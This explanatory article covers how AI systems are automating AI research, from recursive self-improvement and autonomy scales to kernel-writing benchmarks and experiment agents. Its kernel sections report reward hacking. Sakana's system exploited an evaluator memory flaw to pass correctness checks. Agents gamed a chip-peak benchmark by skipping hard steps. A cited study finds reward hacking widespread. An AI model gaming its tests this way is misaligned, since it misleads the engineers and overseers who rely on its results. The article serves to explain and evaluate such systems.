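# AI systems that do AI research and engineering and speed up their own development

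## What AI research and engineering consists of, and what it means to automate it

AI R&D automation is the growing use of AI systems to do the work of the people who research and build AI. The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, describes the state of this automation as of 30 November 2026 in its introductory *Technical primer*. At the leading companies, AI systems write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas, though people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The institute points out that the process could reinforce itself, since better AI systems can take on more of the research that produces better systems. If this loop ran with little or no human work, with each system building or improving its successor, the result would be recursive self-improvement.

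A model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a computer feeds it text, measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. The average error is called the loss. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, produces a model that predicts text. Post-training turns that model into a useful assistant or agent, partly by showing it good answers and partly by rewarding successful attempts. An agent is a model that issues a command, receives the result and then chooses the next command. It can do this because of its harness, the code around the model that gives it tools, memory, a search procedure and checks.

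### From Good's argument to the companies' goals

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that machines could improve themselves in a loop. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and argued that people would never need to invent anything else.

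The argument starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything, so it doesn't apply to the years when AI does only part of the work. It also assumes that design takes only thought, whereas modern AI research depends on experiments, which need chips.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three kinds of self-modifying program that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished in 2015. The first changes its own code without getting any better, as some computer viruses do. The second gets better within a fixed method, with diminishing returns. The third improves its own ability to improve, which is the strong form of self-improvement. The 2026 paper found no deployed system that had convincingly achieved this strong form.

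AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering tasks were easier to automate than coming up with ideas. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on how far automating AI research could go. According to the workshop report, *When AI Builds AI*, companies were already using their own systems to speed up research, and experts disagreed about the limit. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research. An OpenAI employee quoted in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments that people direct.

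### One idea's passage through a laboratory

AI research and engineering is easiest to understand by following a single idea. Attention is the part of a language model through which each token draws on the tokens before it. In full attention, the model compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. A researcher wonders whether the model could make fewer comparisons without performing worse. Coming up with this question takes a few days of reading and conversation and almost no compute, but nobody can quickly check whether the question was a good one.

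Two Chinese laboratories took up this question and came to opposite answers. Jiyan He and colleagues (2026), in *ZGCM-1*, documented the building of an open model with 7.39 billion parameters at the Zhongguancun Academy and its sister institute. The company MiniMax explained its own choice in MiniMax's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

Next, a research engineer, or now a coding agent, prototypes the new mechanism in an ordinary research framework, which takes hours or days and one or two chips. Simple tests catch most mistakes within minutes by checking that the code runs, that no token draws on later tokens, and that the loss falls on a toy dataset. In the ZGCM design, 27 of the model's 32 layers limit each token's attention to a window of 128 tokens, and the other five keep full attention.

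A prototype of this kind may run too slowly to show whether the idea saves anything. A performance engineer then writes a kernel, a small program that runs one operation on an AI chip. This can take a scarce specialist days or weeks, but it needs little compute. The result can be checked more clearly than at any other stage, because the output must match that of the slow version and a timer measures the speed.

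Small experiments come next. The ZGCM team trained models with six versions of attention, each on 10 billion tokens, using eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. At the speed they report for the fastest version, one run takes about a day and a half. That version had five windowed layers for each full-attention layer and matched full attention's loss of 1.93. A version with three windowed layers for each full one had a slightly lower loss, 1.92, but ran slower. A researcher has to design the comparison and someone has to watch the runs. The result is then a single number for each version, but it is less decisive than it looks, because the six versions did not have equal parameter counts and the test texts were only 4,096 tokens long.

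So the laboratory needs a scaling test to see whether the result survives in a larger model, a longer training run or a longer text. Often it does not. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) compared several substitutes for full attention that use less compute, in models of 350 million parameters, and also tried a new way of passing information between layers. The gain from that addition shrank as the models grew or trained for longer. MiniMax found that its small models combining full attention with a less compute-intensive kind did as well as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the day, but larger versions were clearly deficient at multi-hop reasoning, in which the model must connect several separate facts. The company then devised proxy measures for that weakness. But as LMSYS (2025), a group that develops software for running models, pointed out, there is no guarantee that a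 new proxy still tracks real ability at the next scale up. A scaling test can occupy researchers and infrastructure engineers for weeks and use many times the compute of a small experiment, and its result may still be open to argument.

Most of the money goes to the full training run. ZGCM-1, a small model by the standards of the leading companies, was trained on about 4.2 trillion tokens in general pre-training, some 420 times as many as in each small experiment, and then on another 0.6 trillion to extend it to longer texts. Based on the reported chip speed, general pre-training took very roughly 90,000 chip-hours, compared with about 290 for one small experiment. Engineers and monitoring agents can spot crashed machines and sudden jumps in the loss within minutes, but a poor choice of attention mechanism may not become apparent for weeks, and few laboratories can afford a second full run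 to test an alternative.

In post-training, other specialists assemble examples and tasks. Feedback is fast where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, and much vaguer for good writing or sound advice. The attention mechanism chosen earlier can cause problems again at this stage. Coding agents make many attempts that start from the same body of code, and processing that shared code only once saves a lot of computation. According to AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, some implementations of efficient attention had no built-in way to do this.

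Evaluation is quick by comparison, often taking only hours. Raschka notes that on one test with texts of 128,000 tokens, a full-attention version of M2 scored 90 and a sliding-window version scored 72. The senior people who make the decision must judge how well such scores reflect what users will want. MiniMax kept full attention for M2, while the ZGCM team adopted the sliding window, which ran almost four times as fast at 256,000 tokens. Both choices may have been right, since the ZGCM team was building a small academic model and MiniMax a commercial one meant for long agent tasks. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reported in May 2026 that MiniMax's next series would drop full attention.

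Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, divides AI development into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting them, choosing what to try next). Engineering results can mostly be checked quickly and clearly, while checks on research are slow or expensive, or must wait for the next generation of models. So far, automation has gone further where results are easier to check. Nine core contributors to ZGCM-1 rated how independently AI had worked on eleven parts of the project, on a scale from 1 to 5. The team settled on level 4 for experimentation and monitoring and for deployment, meaning that AI planned and carried out the work within goals people had set. Designing the architecture and the learning algorithm got level 2, meaning that AI followed procedures people had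 specified. These ratings are one team's opinions about its own project, but the gap is wide, and no contributor rated either design task above 3.

Nine stages are still a coarse description of the job. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, breaks it into six categories and more than sixty tasks, including keeping large computing clusters running and fixing training runs that go wrong. The list is meant to correct forecasts that rely on benchmarks. Fine-tuning a small model is a convenient test, but it has little in common with coordinating five projects across a million lines of code when nobody has defined success. Epoch AI cautions that the list is based on how humans work now, and that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like this.

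### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that AI is "doing AI research" may mean that AI does some of the tasks, that it does the whole job, that it speeds up progress, or that each improved system is also better at making the next improvement. A hypothetical laboratory shows how much these claims differ. It has one cluster of chips, which can finish twelve scaling tests a year, and three researchers who keep the cluster fully occupied.

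If an AI system took over all the coding and monitoring, it would be doing many of the tasks in AI research and engineering, but not the whole job. Researchers would still choose what to test and work out what the results mean, and without them the cluster would have nothing useful to run.

If the laboratory then gets a better system, one that chooses tests and reads results exactly as well as the three researchers did, AI does the whole job. The laboratory saves three salaries, but progress is no faster, because its chips still limit it to twelve tests a year and it learns only as much from each test as before.

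Suppose the system then finds a way to get the same information from half the compute, so the laboratory runs twenty-four tests a year and the pace of progress doubles. But the laboratory uses what it learns to build models that translate better and cost less to run, and these are no better at designing experiments. Progress stays at twice the old pace. For the fourth claim to hold, the new models would have to raise the pace again, and so would their successors. Even then, the gains could dwindle if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than the systems' ability to find them.

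The claims could also come true in different orders. In a laboratory with idle chips and too few programmers, coding agents could speed up progress long before AI did the whole job.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan drew similar distinctions in September 2026, in response to a chart of automation inside Anthropic, and cited software engineering as the precedent. At many companies, AI now writes nearly all the code. These companies still employ engineers and release new versions moderately faster, but it is unclear how much users have benefited. Narayanan expects the same pattern in AI research. He thinks AI will take over whatever people can specify as a task, and people will keep the work between those tasks, which is hard to specify but still essential.

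Anthropic disagrees about how much that remainder will slow progress. It argues that most progress is incremental (make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it, try again), and that even if AI never acquires good research taste, people who only set direction can steer far more work than before. ZGCM-1 gives the first point some support. Its makers estimate that they reached a given loss about 4.2 times as fast as a standard recipe would, a figure they get by multiplying four modest gains, including 1.4 from the new attention scheme. MiniMax's trouble is a reason for caution about the second point, because the problem appeared only at a scale where each test was expensive, and more workers would not have made the tests cheaper. Narayanan's precedent comes from a different field, and he grants that it guarantees nothing, while Anthropic is describing its own business. Neither argument, even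 if correct, settles the fourth claim.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that evidence for that claim would have to show improvements in one cycle adding to the capacity for improvement in the next. A rising share of work done by AI is not enough. According to the same paper, agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure can form the loop together, although it is commonly pictured as a single program rewriting itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists several ways for gains to carry over: changes to the code and design of AI systems, better data, and many agents that specialise and divide the labour.

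### Levels of autonomy

Several groups have proposed scales for how much of the work people leave to AI. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses six levels, from 0 to 5, and most everyday terms fit on its scale. A tool carries out a calculation or one bounded task on request (levels 0 and 1). A research intern is closest to level 3. It picks experiments, runs them and learns from the results, but people fix the question and the permitted actions in advance. An independent researcher, at level 4, forms its own subsidiary questions within a broad field, while people supply the goals, resources, ethical limits and points of review. OpenAI has adopted both the intern and the researcher as targets. A system that could design and develop its own successor would go beyond both. The scale measures how much people intervene, not the quality of the work, so a level 4 system may do poor science.

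A different ladder appeared in September 2026, in a paper by 35 Chinese researchers, some of them at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They gave it the title *The Last AI Built by Humans*. Part of its appeal, as Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* explains, is that self-improvement might contain the rising cost of developing new models. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) sets out the five levels:

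1. AI carries out upgrades that people designed.
2. AI diagnoses its own weak spots and decides how to fix them.
3. AI takes over decisions about what the model learns next.
4. AI also takes over decisions about how the model adapts once it is in use.
5. AI can redesign the improvement process itself.

The researchers sorted 491 existing papers onto this ladder. About three quarters landed on the first two levels and 5.9% on the fifth. The fifth level includes any paper whose method touches the improvement process, and the researchers still consider sustained gains from one model generation to the next an unsolved problem. At this level, people may still set the objectives, protect the tests, grant resources and veto a release. The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, describes recursive self-improvement as the full automation of AI research and development, with no need for human intervention.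 A system could therefore reach level 5 without meeting the institute's definition.

The companies set different thresholds again in their own safety policies, and the four claims help to tell them apart. The Rundown AI compares three of these policies. Google DeepMind's threshold is a version of the second claim, AI that fully automates a team working on AI capabilities at roughly comparable cost. Anthropic's threshold can be met through either the second claim or the third, by AI that replaces all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost or by automated research that sharply accelerates development. Anthropic admits that this threshold has been hard to apply. OpenAI places fully automated AI research at its highest level of risk. One of its indicators is that improvements from one model generation to the next consistently take a fifth of the time equivalent work took in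 2024. At that point, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has defined adequate safeguards.

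## Writing fast low-level code for AI chips

Kernel writing is the stage of AI development whose results are easiest to check. Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do thousands of small calculations at once, though Google also designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. Researchers usually write a model in PyTorch, a framework of ready-made operations that each run one or more kernels.

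Slow kernels cost money, and they can also distort research. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, explains that engineers have spent years tuning kernels for established model designs. A new design that needs less arithmetic in theory can therefore lose a timed comparison merely because nobody has written a fast kernel for it. *KernelBench* notes that FlashAttention, a kernel that greatly speeds up attention, appeared five years after the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. After Nvidia released a new generation of chips, engineers needed another two years to adapt FlashAttention to them.

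### Why a correct program can waste most of a chip

A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster one close to the circuits that do the arithmetic. On Nvidia's H100, the main memory can deliver 3.35 terabytes a second, while the chip can do about 990 trillion operations a second when it multiplies matrices of 16-bit numbers. It could therefore do almost 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A program that fetches a number, does one operation on it and sends it back will give correct results, but the arithmetic circuits will be idle nearly all the time.

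Suppose a model has to double every number in a 1 GB tensor (an array of numbers), add a constant to each, and replace any negative results with zero. These are called elementwise operations because each number in the result depends on only one number in the input. If three separate kernels do the work, each reads 1 GB and writes 1 GB, so 6 GB moves between the chip and its main memory. At 3.35 terabytes a second, that takes about 1.8 milliseconds. A fused kernel reads each number once, does all three operations while the number is in fast memory, and writes the result once. It moves 2 GB and takes about 0.6 milliseconds, though it does the same arithmetic.

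The general rule is the roofline, which gets its name from the shape of its graph:

$$\text{attainable rate} = \min(\text{peak arithmetic rate},\ \text{bandwidth} \times \text{arithmetic per byte})$$

Bandwidth is the number of bytes the main memory can move each second, and arithmetic per byte is the number of operations the program does for each byte moved. With 16-bit numbers, the three separate kernels read two bytes and write two bytes for every operation. Their ceiling is therefore 3.35 trillion × 1/4, or about 0.84 trillion operations a second, which is less than a thousandth of the chip's peak. Fusion triples the arithmetic per byte and so triples the ceiling, but memory bandwidth still limits the speed, so faster arithmetic circuits would not help either version.

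Matrix multiplication is at the other extreme. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* gives the example of multiplying two 16-bit matrices with 4,096 rows and columns each. This takes about 137 billion operations but moves only about 96 MB if the kernel reads each input once and writes the output once. At more than 1,300 operations per byte, arithmetic is the limit. On an H100, the operations take at least 0.14 milliseconds, while moving the data takes only about 0.03. To approach the 0.14-millisecond minimum, a kernel has to use tiling, which means loading a block of each matrix into fast memory and using every number in the block many times before moving on. Without tiling, the kernel would fetch the same numbers repeatedly, and memory would become the limit.

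The roofline also limits how fast a chatbot can answer. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives the example of GLM-5, an open model, on a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. To produce one token for one user, the server has to read about 21 GB of parameters. Its combined memory bandwidth is 64 TB a second, so it can't produce more than about 3,047 tokens a second for that user unless it gets several tokens from each read.

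Sometimes the best way to speed up a program is to skip unnecessary work. One of the Stanford tasks multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The reference program builds the full diagonal matrix, including the zeros. A model wrote a kernel that instead scaled each row of the other matrix by the matching diagonal entry, and it ran 13 times as fast.

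### The generation loop

Ouyang and colleagues' KernelBench benchmark has 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations that a kernel could fuse, and 50 complete model architectures. In each task, a language model receives a reference PyTorch program and has to write a faster replacement.

The model usually writes a candidate program in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for its GPUs, or in Triton, a higher-level language whose compiler handles much of the memory management. The compiler translates the candidate into machine instructions or returns an error message. If the candidate compiles, the test harness runs it on five sets of random inputs and compares the results with the reference program's. The harness accepts small differences, of about 0.01, because rounding changes when a program does the same arithmetic in a different order. It then times the candidate over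 repeated runs. A profiler, a tool that records how busy the memory and the arithmetic circuits were, can show where the time went. The error messages, timings and profile go back to the model, which uses them to write the next candidate.

A score has to reflect both correctness and speed, since a model could produce a few brilliant kernels and many broken ones. Ouyang and colleagues therefore defined fast_p, the share of tasks on which the kernel is correct and more than p times as fast as the reference:

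$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(\text{correct}_i \wedge \text{speed-up}_i > p)$$

N is the number of tasks, and the bold 1 equals 1 for a task that meets both conditions and 0 otherwise. For example, if a model attempts four tasks and writes one wrong kernel and three correct ones with speed-ups of 0.8, 1.3 and 2.5, its fast_0, which measures correctness alone, is 75%, its fast_1 is 50% and its fast_2 is 25%.

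In February 2025, the best models available matched PyTorch's speed in fewer than 20% of cases on a single attempt. DeepSeek-R1 did so on 36% of the short sequences but only 2% of the full architectures. Many kernels failed to compile or crashed, and many of those that ran gave wrong answers. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the models had seen too little CUDA code in training, since it made up only 0.073% of a popular collection of training code.

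Scores have since risen. A March 2026 leaderboard, Wizwand's *Kernel Generation on KernelBench AVG Level-1 2 3*, lists a fast_1 of 77% for Claude Opus 4.6. Part of the gain comes from the harness, because the 2026 entry used a system built for writing kernels, while the 2025 models had one try. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* reports that the PyTorch team's own agent has produced correct kernels for all 250 tasks.

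### Sampling, refinement, evolution and training

The simplest way to use more computing power is repeated sampling, which means asking the model for many independent candidates and keeping the fastest correct one. On the short sequences, this raised DeepSeek-V3's fast_1 from 4% with one attempt to 37% with a hundred. But it can't help much where the model has almost no chance of succeeding. A hundred attempts at each of 34 convolution tasks (convolution is an operation common in image models) produced no correct kernel.

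Refinement shows the model its previous candidate along with the errors and timings. With this feedback, DeepSeek-R1 went from 36% to 72% on the short sequences within ten rounds. When Ouyang and colleagues gave both methods ten calls to the model, refinement did better in five of six comparisons. Refinement depends on the model's ability to use the feedback, and some weaker models gained little.

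Refinement is also better at repairing kernels than at speeding them up. In a May 2026 comparison on Triton tasks, successive rounds of the kernel-writing agent GEAK raised the share of kernels that compiled from 52.3% to 68.8%, while the average speed-up fell from 1.58 to 1.44. The newly repaired kernels lowered the average because they were slow, with an average speed-up of 1.16 in the first round of repairs, so the drop doesn't mean that good kernels got slower. Nearly half of the correct kernels in the comparison ran slower than ordinary PyTorch.

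Evolutionary search keeps a collection of working kernels and uses them as parents for new ones, so it can return to a design that was slower at first but had more room to improve. *CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026) describes a system of this kind that ranked first on three public leaderboards of SOL-ExecBench, Nvidia's kernel benchmark for its B200 chips. The system archives every correct kernel and its ancestry. A language model reads the archive, picks a parent or chooses to start a new design, and gives each of many agents one direction to try. On the 209 problems of those leaderboards, the resulting kernels ran 4.4 times as fast as the benchmark's reference code.

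Dumoulin also compared this controller with a fixed mathematical rule for choosing which branch to explore. Given equal time, the controller won on 35 of 38 problems by making 2.4 times as many correct attempts. At the largest scale, with over a thousand agents running at once, the limit was how fast the system could get reliable timings. One fix to how it restarted its test processes increased the evaluation rate by a factor of 3.6. Even in a task with such quick feedback, adding agents stops helping once they have to wait for a chip to test on.

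Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, unlike the other three methods. The model writes kernels during training, and the training process reinforces whatever led to correct and fast ones. Training happens once, and every later task benefits. On the March 2026 leaderboard, Kernel-Smith-235B-RL, which was trained this way, has a fast_1 of 70%, against 62% for Qwen3-235B, a general model of the same size in the same harness. The danger is that training also reinforces any shortcuts the test rewards. Some agents, for example, learned to call Nvidia's ready-made matrix library instead of writing a kernel, which is sensible engineering but teaches a model little about programming a GPU.

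### Measuring against the chip

Harnesses affect the results so much that early scores understated what models could do. For *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (February 2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, removed 45 defective tasks from KernelBench, added 14 harder ones from recent AI models and built a better harness. The harness ran eight attempts in parallel, started new attempts from the more successful earlier ones and made up to 300 attempts per problem. Three models that had averaged a speed-up of 1.05 in the original tests reached 1.81 between them. A newer model, o3-mini, reached 1.81 by itself, and the best kernels from all the models together reached 2.01.

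These speedups are geometric means, and METR recorded a speedup of 1 for any task where every attempt was slower than the reference, so the average could not fall below 1. The kernels were also cheap to produce. Optimising a model with o3-mini paid for itself if the model ran for more than 27 hours on an H100, whereas a human engineer's work on one kernel often costs thousands of dollars.

But METR was careful not to conclude that AI could replace kernel engineers. The reference programs were plain PyTorch, which is much easier to beat than the code at a leading AI company. Every task ran on a single chip, and none included the backward pass, the part of training that computes how to adjust each parameter. The agents never wrote anything as sophisticated as FlashAttention 2, and they failed when METR asked them to adapt it to new constraints.

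Speed-up scores depend on the choice of baseline, which is a problem because a slow reference makes every kernel look good. *KernelBench-Hard* (Arledge, 2026), a separate benchmark that builds on the Stanford one, instead scores kernels against the chip's limits. The score is the fraction of the peak that a kernel achieves, averaged over several input shapes. The peak is the chip's memory bandwidth for kernels limited by memory, and its peak arithmetic rate for kernels limited by arithmetic. The chip Arledge uses has a bandwidth of about 1,800 GB a second, so a memory-limited kernel that moves 1,350 GB a second scores 0.75.

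This is a more demanding measure, but agents can still game it. One task calls for multiplying matrices of 8-bit numbers, and agents can reach 80–90% of the peak by converting the numbers to 16 bits, which skips the hard part. In another, they can roughly double the speed by leaving out a step that keeps rounding errors from building up, and the test inputs are not extreme enough to reveal the errors. Arledge publishes the transcripts of all runs and, in a funding application (Manifund's *KernelBench*), describes disqualifying several impressive results after audits.

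Little room for improvement remains on simple operations. The PyTorch team found that its agent's kernels reached 89% of the roofline on the 100 single operations of the original KernelBench, running on an H100, so a perfect kernel would on average be only about 12% faster. The agent's kernels beat those of PyTorch's own compiler on 65 of the 100 tasks. The agent achieved these results partly by using the profiler's measurements to decide what to change.

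Fusing a long series of operations into a megakernel, a single program that the chip launches once, can produce larger gains. In July 2026, *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had written the first genuine megakernel on another of Arledge's benchmarks. It ran 18.71 times as fast as an optimised PyTorch version, compared with 14.4 for Claude Opus 4.8, 11.14 for GLM-5.2 and 4.34 for GPT-5.5. METR's agents of early 2025 produced nothing comparable.

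### AlphaEvolve and the AI CUDA Engineer

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known AI system whose code sped up the training of a leading model. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, a first version of the code and an evaluator, a program that scores candidates. AlphaEvolve draws earlier programs from a database and includes them in prompts asking language models to propose changes. It compiles and scores the new programs, and adds only the best correct ones to the database. To keep the search from settling too early on one design, it can maintain separate populations of programs, or keep the best program of each kind (such as the best short one and the best long one) even when another kind scores higher.

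Google applied this loop to a matrix multiplication kernel that it uses to train Gemini. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for dividing the matrices into tiles, not a new way to multiply them. Large tiles let the kernel reuse each number more often, but they may not fit in fast memory or may leave parts of the chip idle. The best size depends on the matrices. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve had no information about the hardware and worked only from measured running times. The rule it found made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule human experts had designed. Google DeepMind reported that this cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

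AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this was a small example of an AI system helping to train its successor. People chose the kernel, wrote the evaluator and decided to adopt the result. Google has since released MaxKernel, a more general tool for writing TPU kernels. *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* (Voss, 2026) reports that its kernels ran 2.32 times as fast as human-written versions on eight production kernels, and 1.58 times as fast on a set of 50 test tasks.

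The AI CUDA Engineer, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in February 2025, shows why the evaluator needs careful checking. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. The system first rewrites a PyTorch module as a plain function, so that every parameter the operation uses is visible to the model. It then translates the function into CUDA, passing error messages back to the model until the kernel works. Next, it uses evolutionary search to look for faster versions. Each prompt shows up to five earlier kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and four language models propose new ones. Finally, the system archives successful kernels and retrieves related ones as examples for later tasks.

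Sakana reported that 186 of the 250 KernelBench tasks now ran at least as fast as in PyTorch, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times among them. A few showed gains of 50 times or more. Within days, outside programmers ran some of the published kernels and found that the largest speed-ups were false. One kernel with a listed speed-up of about 150 times was slower than PyTorch. Sakana acknowledged that its search had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels escape the correctness check, and tightened the tests.

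METR found an example of such a flaw. The test harness ran the reference program first, which left the correct answer in the chip's memory. When the candidate kernel then allocated memory for its own output, it apparently received the same stretch of memory. The correct answer was already there, so the kernel passed the test without calculating it.

An evolutionary search makes this kind of error more likely to matter. If one candidate in a thousand wrongly passes the test with an implausibly fast time, the search will select it and build on it. The median of 1.52 is less sensitive to a few false results than the headline figures were, but the count of 186 successes depends on the same tests.

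Better-informed teams have run into similar trouble since. In its *Case Study* (2026), the start-up Wafer describes a kernel that appeared to achieve a 104-fold speed-up but was reading meaningless data from memory. It passed every check until the team added one for consistent behaviour. Such cases are common. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* found reward hacking in 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations it examined.

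### What production use demands

A kernel that passes a sound benchmark may still be useless to a company that serves a model to millions of people. *FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, MLSys 2026) introduces a benchmark built from recorded workloads to find out what else a kernel needs for that use.

Kernels also need to handle inputs of varying shapes. KernelBench tests each kernel on inputs of one fixed size, but in real use the size changes with the number of users and the length of their texts. Xing and colleagues ran several open models on prompts from real conversations and recorded the inputs each kernel received, which gave them 2,474 test cases for 79 kernels. Testing on fixed sizes encourages agents to build those sizes into the code. In tests on AMD's chips, kernels that coding agents wrote from scratch often failed on new shapes for this reason.

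Specialising kernels can also be worthwhile if the system knows when to use each version. Databricks' *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* reports that kernels generated for one particular model ran 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best ones in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Human engineers could rarely justify writing separate kernels for every model and size, so being able to generate them easily may change which kernels are worth having.

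Different kernels need different tests of numerical precision. For ordinary kernels, Xing and colleagues require every output to be close to the reference. Kernels that use 8-bit numbers to save time make larger errors, and a tolerance loose enough to accept all of these would also accept real mistakes. The benchmark therefore keeps the tolerance tight but requires only a set share of the outputs, such as 95%, to meet it. A kernel that picks the next token at random has no single correct output, so the harness runs it many times and checks that each token comes up about as often as it should. In training, a small error can affect millions of later updates. METR notes that engineers also judge kernels by the performance of the whole model and by whether training remains stable.

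The kernel must then fit into the software that runs the model. Xing and colleagues wrote a dispatcher that picks the fastest approved kernel for each incoming operation's shape, or uses the existing kernel if there is none. It added less than 0.8% to the time of a request. In one trial, they tested AI-written replacements for a human-written kernel that rescales numbers between layers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's version took 43% longer per call and lengthened the whole request by 0.5%. GPT-5's version took 2.2 times as long per call and lengthened the request by 13%, far more than the difference in call times would suggest. Each figure averages only four requests, but the trial shows why engineers test a kernel inside the full system.

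These models date from 2025, and they did badly on the harder kernels. Their best kernel for a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of the model, ran at 16% of the speed of the human version. By May 2026 agents were doing much better. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team won first place in one track of a contest with 245 submissions, using kernels for a recent variety of attention. Coding agents wrote every line of these kernels. The team still chose the agents and set up their work, so the result shows that agents can do the programming in a demanding case, but not that they can run a production system without engineers.

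### From a faster kernel to a faster training run

A kernel takes up only part of a training run, and speeding it up leaves the rest unchanged. If it accounts for a fraction f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole run becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Amdahl's law limits how much a faster kernel can speed up a whole run. If one kernel accounts for 20% of a 30-day run, it takes six days. Making it twice as fast saves three days, so the run takes 27 days and is 1.11 times as fast. Even if the kernel took no time, the run would still take 24 days, which is 1.25 times as fast.

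The law explains the gap between AlphaEvolve's two figures. A kernel that is 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that saved 1% of Gemini's training time, the kernel must have taken up only about a twentieth of the total training time.

Agents that can work on many kernels at once can speed up a run more. Suppose that kernels of all kinds make up 70% of a run, and that the chips spend the other 30% exchanging data, waiting for one another or recovering from faults. If every kernel improved by the factor of 2.32 that Google reported for its eight, the run would become about 1.66 times as fast. Even if the kernels took no time at all, it would be only about 3.3 times as fast. Most kernel benchmarks use a single chip, so they leave out the communication between chips, which is part of the remaining 30%. Gains are also hard to repeat, since a kernel already at 89% of its roofline can get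 only slightly faster until somebody changes the algorithm or the chip.

Even a modest speedup frees compute for a good deal more research. General pre-training of ZGCM-1, the small academic model from the previous section, took roughly 90,000 chip-hours. If a faster kernel saved a tenth of that, it would free 9,000 chip-hours, enough for about thirty more of the small experiments the team used to choose the model's attention mechanism.

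## Running experiments towards a measurable target

An agent can time a kernel in seconds, and the result hardly changes from one run to the next. Most AI experiments take longer and give noisier results. Testing a new optimizer (the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters) means training a model with it, and a second run with a different random seed will end at a slightly different loss. But as long as the result is a number, a research agent can work in much the same loop as an agent that writes kernels. It proposes a change to a training program, writes the code, runs it, reads the score and decides what to try next. People choose the metric, the time limit and the files the agent may edit.

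In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy (2026), a co-founder of OpenAI, released a very simple version of this called autoresearch. An agent receives a small program that trains a language model on one GPU. It edits the code, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit only if the score improves. The person doesn't edit the Python code and reads the log in the morning. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha calculates that an agent gets through about a hundred experiments a night at this pace.

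### Searching a tree of programs

Autoresearch builds on one current program, so it can't go back to an older design as the evolutionary searches for kernels can. AIDE, an agent from the start-up Weco AI, keeps every program it has tried. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, describe the task as finding

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s \in S} h(s)$$

where S is the set of all possible programs and h(s) is the score that program s gets when it runs. Each program is a node in a tree, and the model adds nodes with three operators. Draft writes a new program from scratch. Debug reads the error log of a broken program and repairs it without changing the approach. Improve makes exactly one change to a working program, so that any difference in the score has one obvious cause.

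AIDE uses a fixed rule, rather than the model, to choose between these operators, and *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) describes the rule in detail. AIDE first writes a set number of drafts, then picks at random between debugging and improving. To debug, it takes a random broken program that hasn't reached the limit on successive repairs. To improve, it takes the working program with the highest score. The model receives a short summary of earlier attempts and their scores, which stops the prompt from growing with every experiment.

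In an invented run, the task is to name plant species from photographs, the score is the share of 1,000 validation photographs that the program gets right, and the rule requires three drafts.

| Step | Operator | Starts from | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft | nothing | Decision trees on colour and shape measurements | 0.710 |
| 2 | Draft | nothing | Small image network | crash |
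| 3 | Draft | nothing | Large pre-trained image network | 0.830 |
| 4 | Debug | step 2 | Correct the mismatched array sizes | 0.790 |
| 5 | Improve | step 3 | Flip and crop the training photographs at random | 0.861 |
| 6 | Improve | step 5 | Different optimizer | 0.852 |
| 7 | Improve | step 5 | Larger photographs | out of memory |
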